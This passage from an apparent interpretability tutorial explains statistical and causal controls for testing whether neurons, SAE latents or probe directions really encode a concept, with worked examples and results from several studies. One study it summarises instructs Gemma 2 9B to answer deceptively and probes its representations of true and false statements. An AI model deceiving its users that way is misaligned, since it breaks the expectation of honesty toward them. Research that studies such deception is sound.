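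A neuron can score well because it happens to lie close to the concept's direction, and testing on held-out inputs doesn't rule this out. Suppose there are 1,000 neurons, each with independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the concept shifts the activation vector by 4 in a random direction. The best possible direction has a d′ of 4 and an AUROC of 0.998. A typical neuron's activation shifts by only 4/√1000, so its d′ is about 0.13 and its AUROC 0.54. The best of the 1,000 neurons has a d′ of about 0.41 and an AUROC of 0.61. It would score the same on new inputs, because it does carry a little information about the concept. But it isn't dedicated to the concept, and any other set of 1,000 perpendicular axes would contain one about as good.

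To check for this, a researcher can rotate all the activation vectors at random, find the highest-scoring coordinate, and repeat with other rotations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on statistical errors in the field, recommends such rotations as one of several baselines that take little compute. A rotation removes whatever was special about the neurons but doesn't change the score of a difference of means, because that direction rotates with the data. If the best real neuron scores no higher than the best rotated coordinate, the network has probably not aligned the concept with a neuron.

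### What each control rules out

A high score can have several innocent explanations, and no control covers them all.

| Control | Explanation it rules out | Explanation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out inputs | The choices fit accidents of the training sample | The result holds only for this dataset |
| A new dataset | The result holds only for the first dataset | Another property accompanies the concept in both |
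| Shuffled labels | The same search would do as well with meaningless labels | The direction tracks a property correlated with the concept |
| Random directions | Almost any direction would do as well | The network gets the information from its input without learning it |
| Untrained networks | The architecture and the input are enough | The direction tracks a correlated property |
| Control task | The probe memorises a label for each word | The direction tracks a correlated property |
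| Matched negatives | The direction tracks a nuisance property that the researcher measured | It tracks one that nobody measured |

The first control works only if the held-out inputs are not used to choose the layer, neuron, sign or threshold. Sentences from the same document should also stay on the same side of the split. A second dataset matters because a neuron's top sentences can have a different pattern in each dataset, as with the BERT neurons described earlier.

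To use shuffled labels, the researcher reassigns the labels to inputs at random and repeats the entire search, including the choice of neuron and the held-out test. After B shuffles, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

Twenty shuffles are enough for a rough test, since the smallest possible p-value is then 0.048. Repeating only the last step for each shuffle would miss the effect of selecting the best neuron. The noise neuron's AUROC of 0.58 is more than three standard errors above chance when considered alone, but it is typical of the best neurons from the shuffles.

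### Grandmother cells and multiple comparisons

The salmon in the paper's title comes from a 2009 brain-imaging study. Researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a scanner, and a standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to social emotions. The analysis tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests.

Searching for a concept neuron carries the same risk. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) addresses it by deriving the scores that chance would produce. A grandmother cell is a hypothetical neuron that responds to a single concept, such as one's grandmother. Knauer and Rodner looked for such neurons in TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, using records from a hospital emergency department. The concepts were diagnosis categories.

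For each concept, they ranked all 2,304 neurons by mutual information. If q is the share of neurons that rank at least as high as a given neuron, that neuron's saliency is −log q. Its selectivity is its saliency for one concept divided by the sum of its saliencies for all C concepts. If the rankings were random and independent, the probability of a selectivity of at least s would be

(1 − s)^(C−1)

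Knauer and Rodner then took the smaller of the saliency and selectivity p-values and multiplied it by the total number of tests, which is twice the number of neurons times the number of concepts. With 20 concepts, this correction raises the p-value for a selectivity of 0.5 from about two in a million to 0.18.

The table shows the neuron with the best combination of saliency and selectivity for each of four prediction tasks.

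| Prediction task | Concept | Selectivity | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | Congenital malformations | 0.73 | 0.000002 |
| Hospitalisation | Transport accidents | 0.62 | 0.006 |
| Death in hospital | Transport accidents | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Critical outcome | Transport accidents | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Two of the four results are significant, but even the highest selectivity is only moderate, and Knauer and Rodner don't claim to have found a grandmother cell. The significance is based on selectivity alone. Saliency can never reach significance, because even the top-ranked neuron has a q of 1/2,304, and multiplying that by the number of tests always gives more than 1.

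The test's weakest point is its assumption of independence, which Knauer and Rodner acknowledge. Neurons in one network are correlated, and so are diagnoses. Shuffling each patient's whole set of diagnoses among patients would preserve both kinds of correlation and be a useful check on these p-values. Even a small p-value doesn't confirm that a neuron's label is right. The inputs most closely related to the "congenital malformations" neuron were recent intensive-care admissions, heart rate and an underactive thyroid, which are weak evidence for that label.

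### Random directions

If a concept dominates a layer, almost any direction will detect it. In the isotropic example, a shift of 100 instead of 4 would give a random direction a typical d′ of 3.2. The concept would be present in the activations, but a good score would be little evidence that the fitted w was special.

A random direction can be isotropic, meaning it is equally likely to point anywhere, or covariance-matched, meaning it tends to point along the directions in which the layer's activations vary most. A researcher can draw a covariance-matched direction by sampling from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the activations and scaling the result to length 1. Taking the difference of means after shuffling the labels gives directions with nearly the same distribution, so the covariance-matched control is a better match than the isotropic one for a difference of means.

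In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built random directions into SAEs. In the "frozen encoder" version, the reading directions stay random while training adjusts the thresholds and the writing directions. In the "frozen decoder" version, the writing directions stay random instead. They then chose the best single latent for each concept, such as a text's language or topic, and measured how accurately it classified new texts. Guessing would score 0.50. The table gives the results for one type of SAE.

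| Model and layer | Trained SAE | Random writing directions, matched | Random reading directions, isotropic | Random reading directions, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 19 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3 8B, layer 16 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.68 |

The fourth column comes closest to testing random virtual neurons. Its latents achieve 62 to 80 per cent of the trained SAE's improvement over guessing. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this partly to the size of the SAEs. The Gemma ones have 73,728 latents, so some will match a concept by chance. A fair baseline for the best latent from a large SAE is therefore the best from an equally large random set, not one random direction.

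The paper's claim that random baselines "match" trained SAEs is too strong. Across SAE types and baselines, trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on this test, even with only three training runs for each. The baseline that comes closest on automatic explanations, scoring 0.88 against 0.90, is also the least random. Its writing directions can move during training as long as their cosine similarity to their starting point stays at 0.8 or above. They can therefore reach a similarity of up to 0.6 with any target at right angles to the start, which could be enough to pick up a real concept.

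### Untrained networks

A network with random weights still passes on a lot of information from its input. Every word has its own vector, so a classifier can learn that sentences containing "terrible" tend to be negative even though the network itself is untrained.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compared BERT with 100 copies of it that had new random weights. The researchers trained a linear classifier on each layer of every model to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than the random copies, although the later layers were starting to score higher. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies.

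The trained model's classifiers are still useful because they detect the concept, but this result limits what one can say about where that ability came from. The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that training added nothing, because a test on 1,000 sentences can miss a modest improvement. Klindt and colleagues found a similar problem in image networks, where cluster directions beat neurons even before training.

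Researchers can narrow down the source of a score with other versions of this control, such as randomising only one block of layers or using a checkpoint from partway through training.

### Control tasks for probes

A classifier can also do well on a held-out test by memorising words. If it learns which words are usually verbs, it will do well on new sentences made of the same words, even if the activations contain nothing about grammar. Shuffling the label of every occurrence separately won't reveal this, because the same word then gets conflicting labels and the classifier has no consistent label to memorise.

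In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) addressed this by giving each distinct word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. For parts of speech, they drew the label from 45 tags in proportion to each tag's frequency. A classifier can learn this control task only by memorising words. Selectivity, in the probing sense mentioned earlier, is the classifier's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The table shows the results for ELMo, an early language model.

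| Classifier | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear classifier is barely more accurate than the linear one on the real task, but it memorises random labels for far more words. Even the linear classifier gets 71 per cent on random labels, which the equations at the start of this section help to explain. If context barely changes a word's activation vector, each distinct word acts as one input, and 1,000 neurons are enough to memorise random yes-or-no labels for about 1,000 words.

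The control task can also change which layer looks best. On the real task, ELMo's first layer was slightly more accurate than its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but the second was more selective, with a selectivity of 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that this is because words are easier to identify from the first layer.

The control score depends on the activations as well as the classifier. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) confirmed this by running a control task on a model with random weights, where accuracy fell substantially for all three probing methods tested. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table with no learned weights can also solve the task, by returning the label a word had in training and guessing the most common label for new words. Low selectivity is therefore a good reason to suspect memorisation, but differences in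 selectivity between models or layers are hard to interpret.

Researchers still use control tasks. For example, *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives each distinct word in its data a random part-of-speech tag. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes control tasks more loosely, as random labels for inputs. Anyone following that description should check that repeated words keep the same label, because otherwise the control will not detect memorisation.

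### Negatives matched on nuisance properties

None of the controls so far can distinguish a concept from something that usually accompanies it. If the French texts in a dataset are on average two standard deviations longer than the others, a unit that responds only to length will have an AUROC of 0.92 for French, and it will pass the held-out and shuffled-label tests. Comparing French texts only with non-French texts of the same length lowers the unit's AUROC to 0.5.

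Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) used this method with unusual care in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model with sparse autoencoders*. They studied a model that processes pulses of light from IceCube, a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice, and trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on the model's summary of each event. One concept was a "clean" event, which has few auxiliary pulses. These are more likely than other pulses to be noise.

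They divided a million events into five separate sets so that they could find latents on some events and confirm them on others. A main candidate needed an AUROC of at least 0.75 on the discovery set and had to survive matching on up to five properties: the number of pulses, the total charge (a measure of brightness), the number of non-auxiliary pulses, and the two angles of the neutrino's true direction. The researchers fixed these rules before testing on the validation set. Each arrow below runs from the original AUROC to the lowest AUROC after matching.

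| Latent | Discovery events | Validation events |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, clean events | 0.91 → 0.82 | 0.91 → 0.79 |
| Clean events, secondary | 0.70 → 0.70 | 0.69 → 0.84 |
| Auxiliary-dominated events | 0.83 → 0.83 | 0.84 → 0.85 |
| Latent 946, rejected | 0.60 → 0.51 | – |

Matching can catch a latent that looks selective if you check only its strongest inputs. Clean events were 15 times as common among the top 1 per cent of latent 946's activations as in the data overall, about the same as for the main latent, but latent 946 barely separated matched events.

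Some of the main latent's fall from 0.91 to 0.79 is a loss of real signal, because matching on total charge controls for brightness, which is both a nuisance property and part of what this latent detects. Among clean events alone, the latent separated bright from dim ones with an AUROC of 0.82, which is why Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues call it a "bright-clean" latent.

In the second row, matching made no difference to the score on the discovery events but raised it by 0.14 on the validation events. Matching changes which events the AUROC is computed on, so it can raise the score as well as lower it, but such a large difference in its effect between the two sets suggests that the estimate is noisy.

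Matching also fails when a nuisance property nearly determines the concept. For the auxiliary latent, the researchers found no usable pairs once they also matched on the number of non-auxiliary pulses, because clean and auxiliary-dominated events hardly overlap in that number. The auxiliary latent therefore passed an easier test than the first latent did.

Changing the input directly avoids the need for matched pairs. When Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues added artificial auxiliary pulses to events, the auxiliary latent became more active and the bright-clean latent less active, as expected from the latents' labels.

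They also repeated the search with four SAEs trained from different random starting points. A counterpart of the bright-clean latent appeared in all four and passed every matching test in three. The original SAE was the only one in which the auxiliary latent passed all the tests that could be run, and one of the other SAEs had no counterpart of it. The bright-clean result is therefore much less likely than the auxiliary one to be an accident of one training run.

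## Testing whether the model uses the direction

A virtual neuron can be sparse, selective and well above chance, and still have no effect on the model's output. The activations may contain information that no later layer uses, or the direction may track something that only correlates with what the model uses. Suppose a layer has one direction for French text and another for accented letters, and later layers use only the accent direction. The French direction would score well on every measure so far, but changing it wouldn't change the output. For this reason, *Understanding AI from the Inside* doesn't count probing alone as mechanistic interpretability.

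*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) compared probing with activation swaps in vision transformers that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the image patches showing the objects, but swapping in activations from another input didn't change the answer. In the middle layers, the same kind of swap changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count.

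Whether a model uses a direction also depends on the task. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of informal early results, describes two features that are both active on the word "green" and have similar top examples. When the model was asked the colour of grass, suppressing the first feature changed the answer to "red", while suppressing the second had no effect. But when the model was asked for the hex code for green, suppressing the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

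### How to change a projection

The usual test is to change the projection, run the rest of the network on the altered activations and compare the outputs. If w has length 1, the common interventions are:

| Intervention | New activation vector | New projection |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the component | a − (w·a)w | 0 |
| Scale it by s | a + (s − 1)(w·a)w | s(w·a) |
| Add a multiple c | a + cw | w·a + c |
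| Set it to a value v | a + (v − w·a)w | v |

Each one leaves everything at right angles to w unchanged.

In the three-neuron layer, the everyday French statement (3, 3, 0) has a projection of 4. Removing the component along the direction turns both this vector and the everyday English statement (1, 1, 1) into (1/3, 1/3, 4/3), so later layers receive the same input for both languages. Setting the French statement's projection to 1, the English value, instead gives (1, 1, 1).

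Removing the direction tests whether the model needs it, and adding more of it tests whether that is enough to change the output. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes an early use of removal by Elazar and colleagues, who found a feature's direction with a probe, removed it and measured the change in performance. If removal changes nothing, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the direction, because the network may hold a copy of the information elsewhere.

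### Why a good reading direction can be a poor target

The two-neuron layer, with activations (t + d, d), shows how removal can go wrong. Scaling the reading direction (1, −1) to length 1 and removing the component along it gives

(d + t/2, d + t/2)

The concept t is still detectable, with an AUROC of 0.64. Neuron 2 also now depends on t, so if the next layer reads only neuron 2, the attempted removal has given the concept an effect on the output that it didn't have before. Removing only the concept requires both the reading direction, r = (1, −1), and the writing direction, s = (1, 0). Subtracting (r·a)s from a leaves (d, d).

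Real probes have a further problem, which Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, trace to axes along which the activations hardly vary. Along each principal component of the activations, the weight of a ridge regression probe is

weight = covariance with the label / (variance + λ/n)

where λ is the penalty and n the number of inputs. Suppose the label has a variance of 1, and one component has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1 with the label. Another has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.0001, which is about what sampling noise alone would produce with 8,000 inputs. Without a penalty, the weights are 0.25 and 1, so the noise gets the larger one. With λ = 10,000, they are 0.19 and 0.00008.

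Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B, using prompts about 8,000 people born in the twentieth century. They fitted directions for birth year at layer 8, then replaced the projection of one person's activation vector onto a direction with that of another person's and measured whether the model's predicted decade changed to match. They compared two probes with a direction trained to make this swap work.

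| Direction | Error in reading the birth year | Error after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Probe without a penalty | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Probe with λ = 10,000 | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Trained on the swap itself | 0.69 | 6.4 |
| No intervention | – | 13.7 |

Both columns give mean squared errors, the first in units of the label's variance and the second in decades squared. Swapping the most accurate probe's projection does no better than not intervening. The comparison slightly favours the penalised probe, because Emneby and colleagues chose λ by that probe's swap error, without held-out data. Even the best direction leaves a typical error of about two and a half decades, so a single direction at this layer controls only part of the answer.

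As the penalty λ grows, the probe turns towards the covariance direction, which is the difference of means for a yes-or-no label. This is consistent with the shortcut-removal experiments of Pahde and colleagues, where the difference of means performed better. But swaps worked best here at an intermediate λ rather than the largest one.

### Random directions of matched size

Any large enough change will disrupt a network, so a changed output alone is weak evidence that the model uses the direction. The control is to make changes of the same size along random directions. If these alter the output just as much, the effect comes from the size of the change rather than the concept.

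Covariance-matched directions are a better control than isotropic random ones here too. In 2024, Stefan at Apollo Research found that isotropic random directions affected GPT-2's output much less than covariance-matched ones, so almost any realistic direction would seem to have an unusually large effect next to an isotropic control.

Matching interventions by size can also fail to make them comparable. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemma 2 9B to answer deceptively and studied a probe for true and false statements. They ranked SAE latents by how closely their writing directions matched the probe's weights, and separately by how strongly the model's preference for "True" over "False" responded to them. Only 22 latents appeared in the top 200 of both rankings. They then removed equal numbers of latents from three groups and counted how often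 the model's answer flipped.

| Test | Latents on both lists | Latents on the probe's list only | Random latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five resamples of the data | 10.5% | 5.9% | 1.0% |
| Held-out statements | 12.2% | 8.5% | 1.0% |

The often-quoted figure of 27 per cent comes from a larger set of 54 shared latents. On held-out statements, the gap between the first two groups is fairly small, so the probe's own latents do have some effect. The random group is a weak control because it matches the number of latents but not the size of the change. Most SAE latents are inactive on any given input, and removing an inactive latent does nothing. A random change of the same size as the one from the shared latents would have been a better comparison.

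### Do class-selective units matter more?

Morcos and colleagues asked in 2018 whether a unit's selectivity predicts its importance to the network. They used a small network trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. For each unit, they computed the class selectivity index, set the unit's activation to zero on every image and measured the rise in test loss.

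On MNIST, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Pooling the layers may exaggerate this, because units in early layers were less selective and removing them did more damage. When Morcos and colleagues looked at each layer separately, they found the negative relationship mostly in early layers and none in later ones. Mutual information predicted a unit's importance equally poorly.

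Overall loss can hide damage to a single class, though. *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes a follow-up in which Zhou and colleagues found that removing selective units reduced accuracy on particular classes, but gains on other classes often left overall accuracy unchanged. The 2018 experiments also removed only single units. For other directions, Morcos and colleagues added random noise to all the units at once, which doesn't test any chosen direction.

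### Training networks to be more or less selective

Removing a unit from a trained network can't show whether the network needed selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed the training. They minimised

classification loss − α × (average class selectivity)

so a negative α discourages selectivity and a positive one encourages it. They trained 20 networks for each setting. The table shows ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes.

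| α | Average selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| −3 | 0.12 | no significant difference from α = 0 |
| 5 | raised | about 25% |

A smaller network trained on CIFAR-10 could lose 60 per cent of its selectivity without losing accuracy, and when it lost about 95 per cent, accuracy fell by roughly 2 points. Raising selectivity reduced accuracy on ResNet18, even at the smallest setting tested. These networks didn't need selective neurons, at least for classifying images.

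But the networks might have moved the selectivity into combinations of neurons. Leavitt and Morcos went on to compute a single-neuron selectivity index for learned linear combinations, which makes their paper the closest precedent for treating directions as virtual neurons.

The researchers first used canonical correlation analysis, which compares two sets of activations while ignoring rotations. Networks trained with a penalty on selectivity differed more from ordinary networks than from one another, so the penalty had done more than rotate the same activations. The researchers then searched each layer for a full set of perpendicular directions with the highest selectivity, fitting the directions on validation images and scoring them on test images. The highest selectivity they found fell as the penalty grew stronger, but it was still consistently higher than that of the neurons. In the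 last two convolutional layers, the penalty hardly changed it.

The evidence that selectivity fell in every direction is weaker than the evidence about neurons. The index requires non-negative values, so Leavitt and Morcos subtracted each projection's minimum, which makes the score depend on a single extreme image. They also optimised as many directions as the layer has units. A network with ten classes needs only ten selective directions, so a few could remain very selective while average selectivity falls. The result for the last layers is expected, because the output layer is a set of linear combinations, one per class, and it can't classify well unless directions that separate the classes exist just before it. The experiments therefore show that a network can do without selective neurons, but leave open whether it needs selective directions.

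### Ten selective neurons in CLIP

Selectivity is also a poor way to rank units that are all selective. *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, a master's thesis by Bocini (2025), scored ten neurons from the vision model CLIP, each linked to a concept such as fire or puppies. Their selectivity scores, which work like an AUROC, were all 0.999 or 1.000. High scores were expected because Bocini had picked neurons known to be selective, but the scores were too similar to distinguish the neurons.

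To compute a causal score, Bocini multiplied each neuron's activation by 0 and by 2 and measured how far the model's final representation of the image, a vector of 640 numbers, moved relative to its magnitude. The scores ranged from 0.08 for mushrooms to 0.31 for fashion models, corresponding to average changes of about 9 and 37 per cent. A robustness score measured how well the activation held up under noise, shuffled image parts and small adversarial changes. Another score measured how often people recognised the concept in images that strongly activated the neuron.

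| Neuron | Selectivity | Causal | Robustness | Human | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Arabic alphabet | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Fashion model | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Puppies | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.36 |

The average separates the neurons, but much of the difference comes from the human score. Without that score, the Arabic neuron moves from seventh place to first. (The thesis also describes this neuron as having "zero causality", although it reports a figure of 0.21.) The ranking covers only ten neurons from one layer, so it is best read as an illustration. The causal score also has no control neurons for comparison, and it measures only how much the output changes, not whether the change fits the concept.

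### How hard the model has to be pushed

Another approach is to gradually increase the push along a direction and record when the output starts to change. Small pushes usually have little effect, but a direction that the model uses should need a smaller push than other directions to change the output.

A 2026 experiment on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 1.7B compared three kinds of direction: difference-of-means directions from matched prompts, such as the same sentences in English and Mandarin; SAE writing directions; and differences between the activations of unrelated prompts, which served as covariance-matched random directions. The researchers rotated an early activation vector towards each direction, keeping its length constant, and measured how far the activations moved near the end of the network. The difference-of-means directions produced a response at much smaller angles than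 the other two, and the SAE directions behaved much like random ones. The output text also changed, and in Qwen a rotation of about 20 degrees towards Mandarin produced up to roughly 80 per cent Mandarin tokens.

A follow-up, *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, used a stricter test. If a model responds to particular directions, a mixture of two of them should be less effective than either one alone. Let x and y be the amounts of the two directions in a push, each divided by the amount that would be enough on its own. The study fitted an exponent p so that the model starts to respond when

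xᵖ + yᵖ = 1

With p = 2, only the overall size of the push matters. With a higher p, a mixture has to be larger, and the last column below gives the extra size an equal mixture needs.

| Kind of direction | Average p | Extra size |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 2.42 | 6% |
| SAE latents | 2.28 | 4% |
| Differences between unrelated prompts | 2.05 | under 1% |
| Isotropic random | 2.03 | under 1% |

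The difference-of-means result held in six model families. The effect is small but consistent, and this time the SAE directions differed from random ones. The study tested only the 33 most active latents of one Gemma 2 9B SAE, and the choice of SAE may matter. In GPT-2, *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* found that directions from sparser SAEs influenced the output more. It is therefore too early to conclude that models treat SAE directions like random ones. A high p also doesn't prove that a direction is meaningful, because some directions found by searching for the highest p didn't otherwise behave like features.

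### Pushing activations where the model never goes

The main objection to all these interventions is that they can create activation vectors that no real input produces. The output may then change because the vector is unusual, not because the network uses the concept. In the three-neuron layer, every sentence has a projection of 1 or 4, so removing the component produces a projection of 0, which the next layer has never received. Stefan acknowledges that some of his results may show only that GPT-2 behaves strangely on unusual activations.

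Using realistic values reduces the problem. Setting the French sentence's projection to 1 produced a vector that a real English sentence has, and Emneby and colleagues took every new projection from a real person's prompt. But a realistic projection can still form an unrealistic combination with the rest of the vector. For a raw projection, the average on concept-free inputs is usually a better choice than zero, though the average is not always the safest value. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their average did more damage than setting them to zero, perhaps because ReLU units often output zero and rarely output their average. Keeping the vector's length constant, as in the rotation experiments, rules out only unusual lengths.

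Random directions matched for covariance also help, because if unfamiliar activations were the whole explanation, changes of the same size along those directions should affect the output about as much. The way the output changes is also informative, since a general breakdown is unlikely to move a predicted birth decade towards that of the person whose projection was swapped in. Tiwari and colleagues checked that the model still answered "True" or "False" every time, although a network can also give well-formed answers when its activations are outside their normal range. Removing the shared latents took away only 5.7 per cent of the activation vector's length on average. In one test, 86 answers flipped from "True" to "False" and only 4 flipped the other way, as one would expect from removing evidence for "True".

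Leavitt and Morcos avoided the objection by training new networks, but their method shows what a network needs to learn rather than what an existing one uses. For an existing model, effects are most convincing when the projection stays within its natural range. In the three-neuron layer, adding 3 to an English sentence's projection is a fair test because it produces a value that French sentences have, while adding 30 is unfair because it pushes the projection outside that range.
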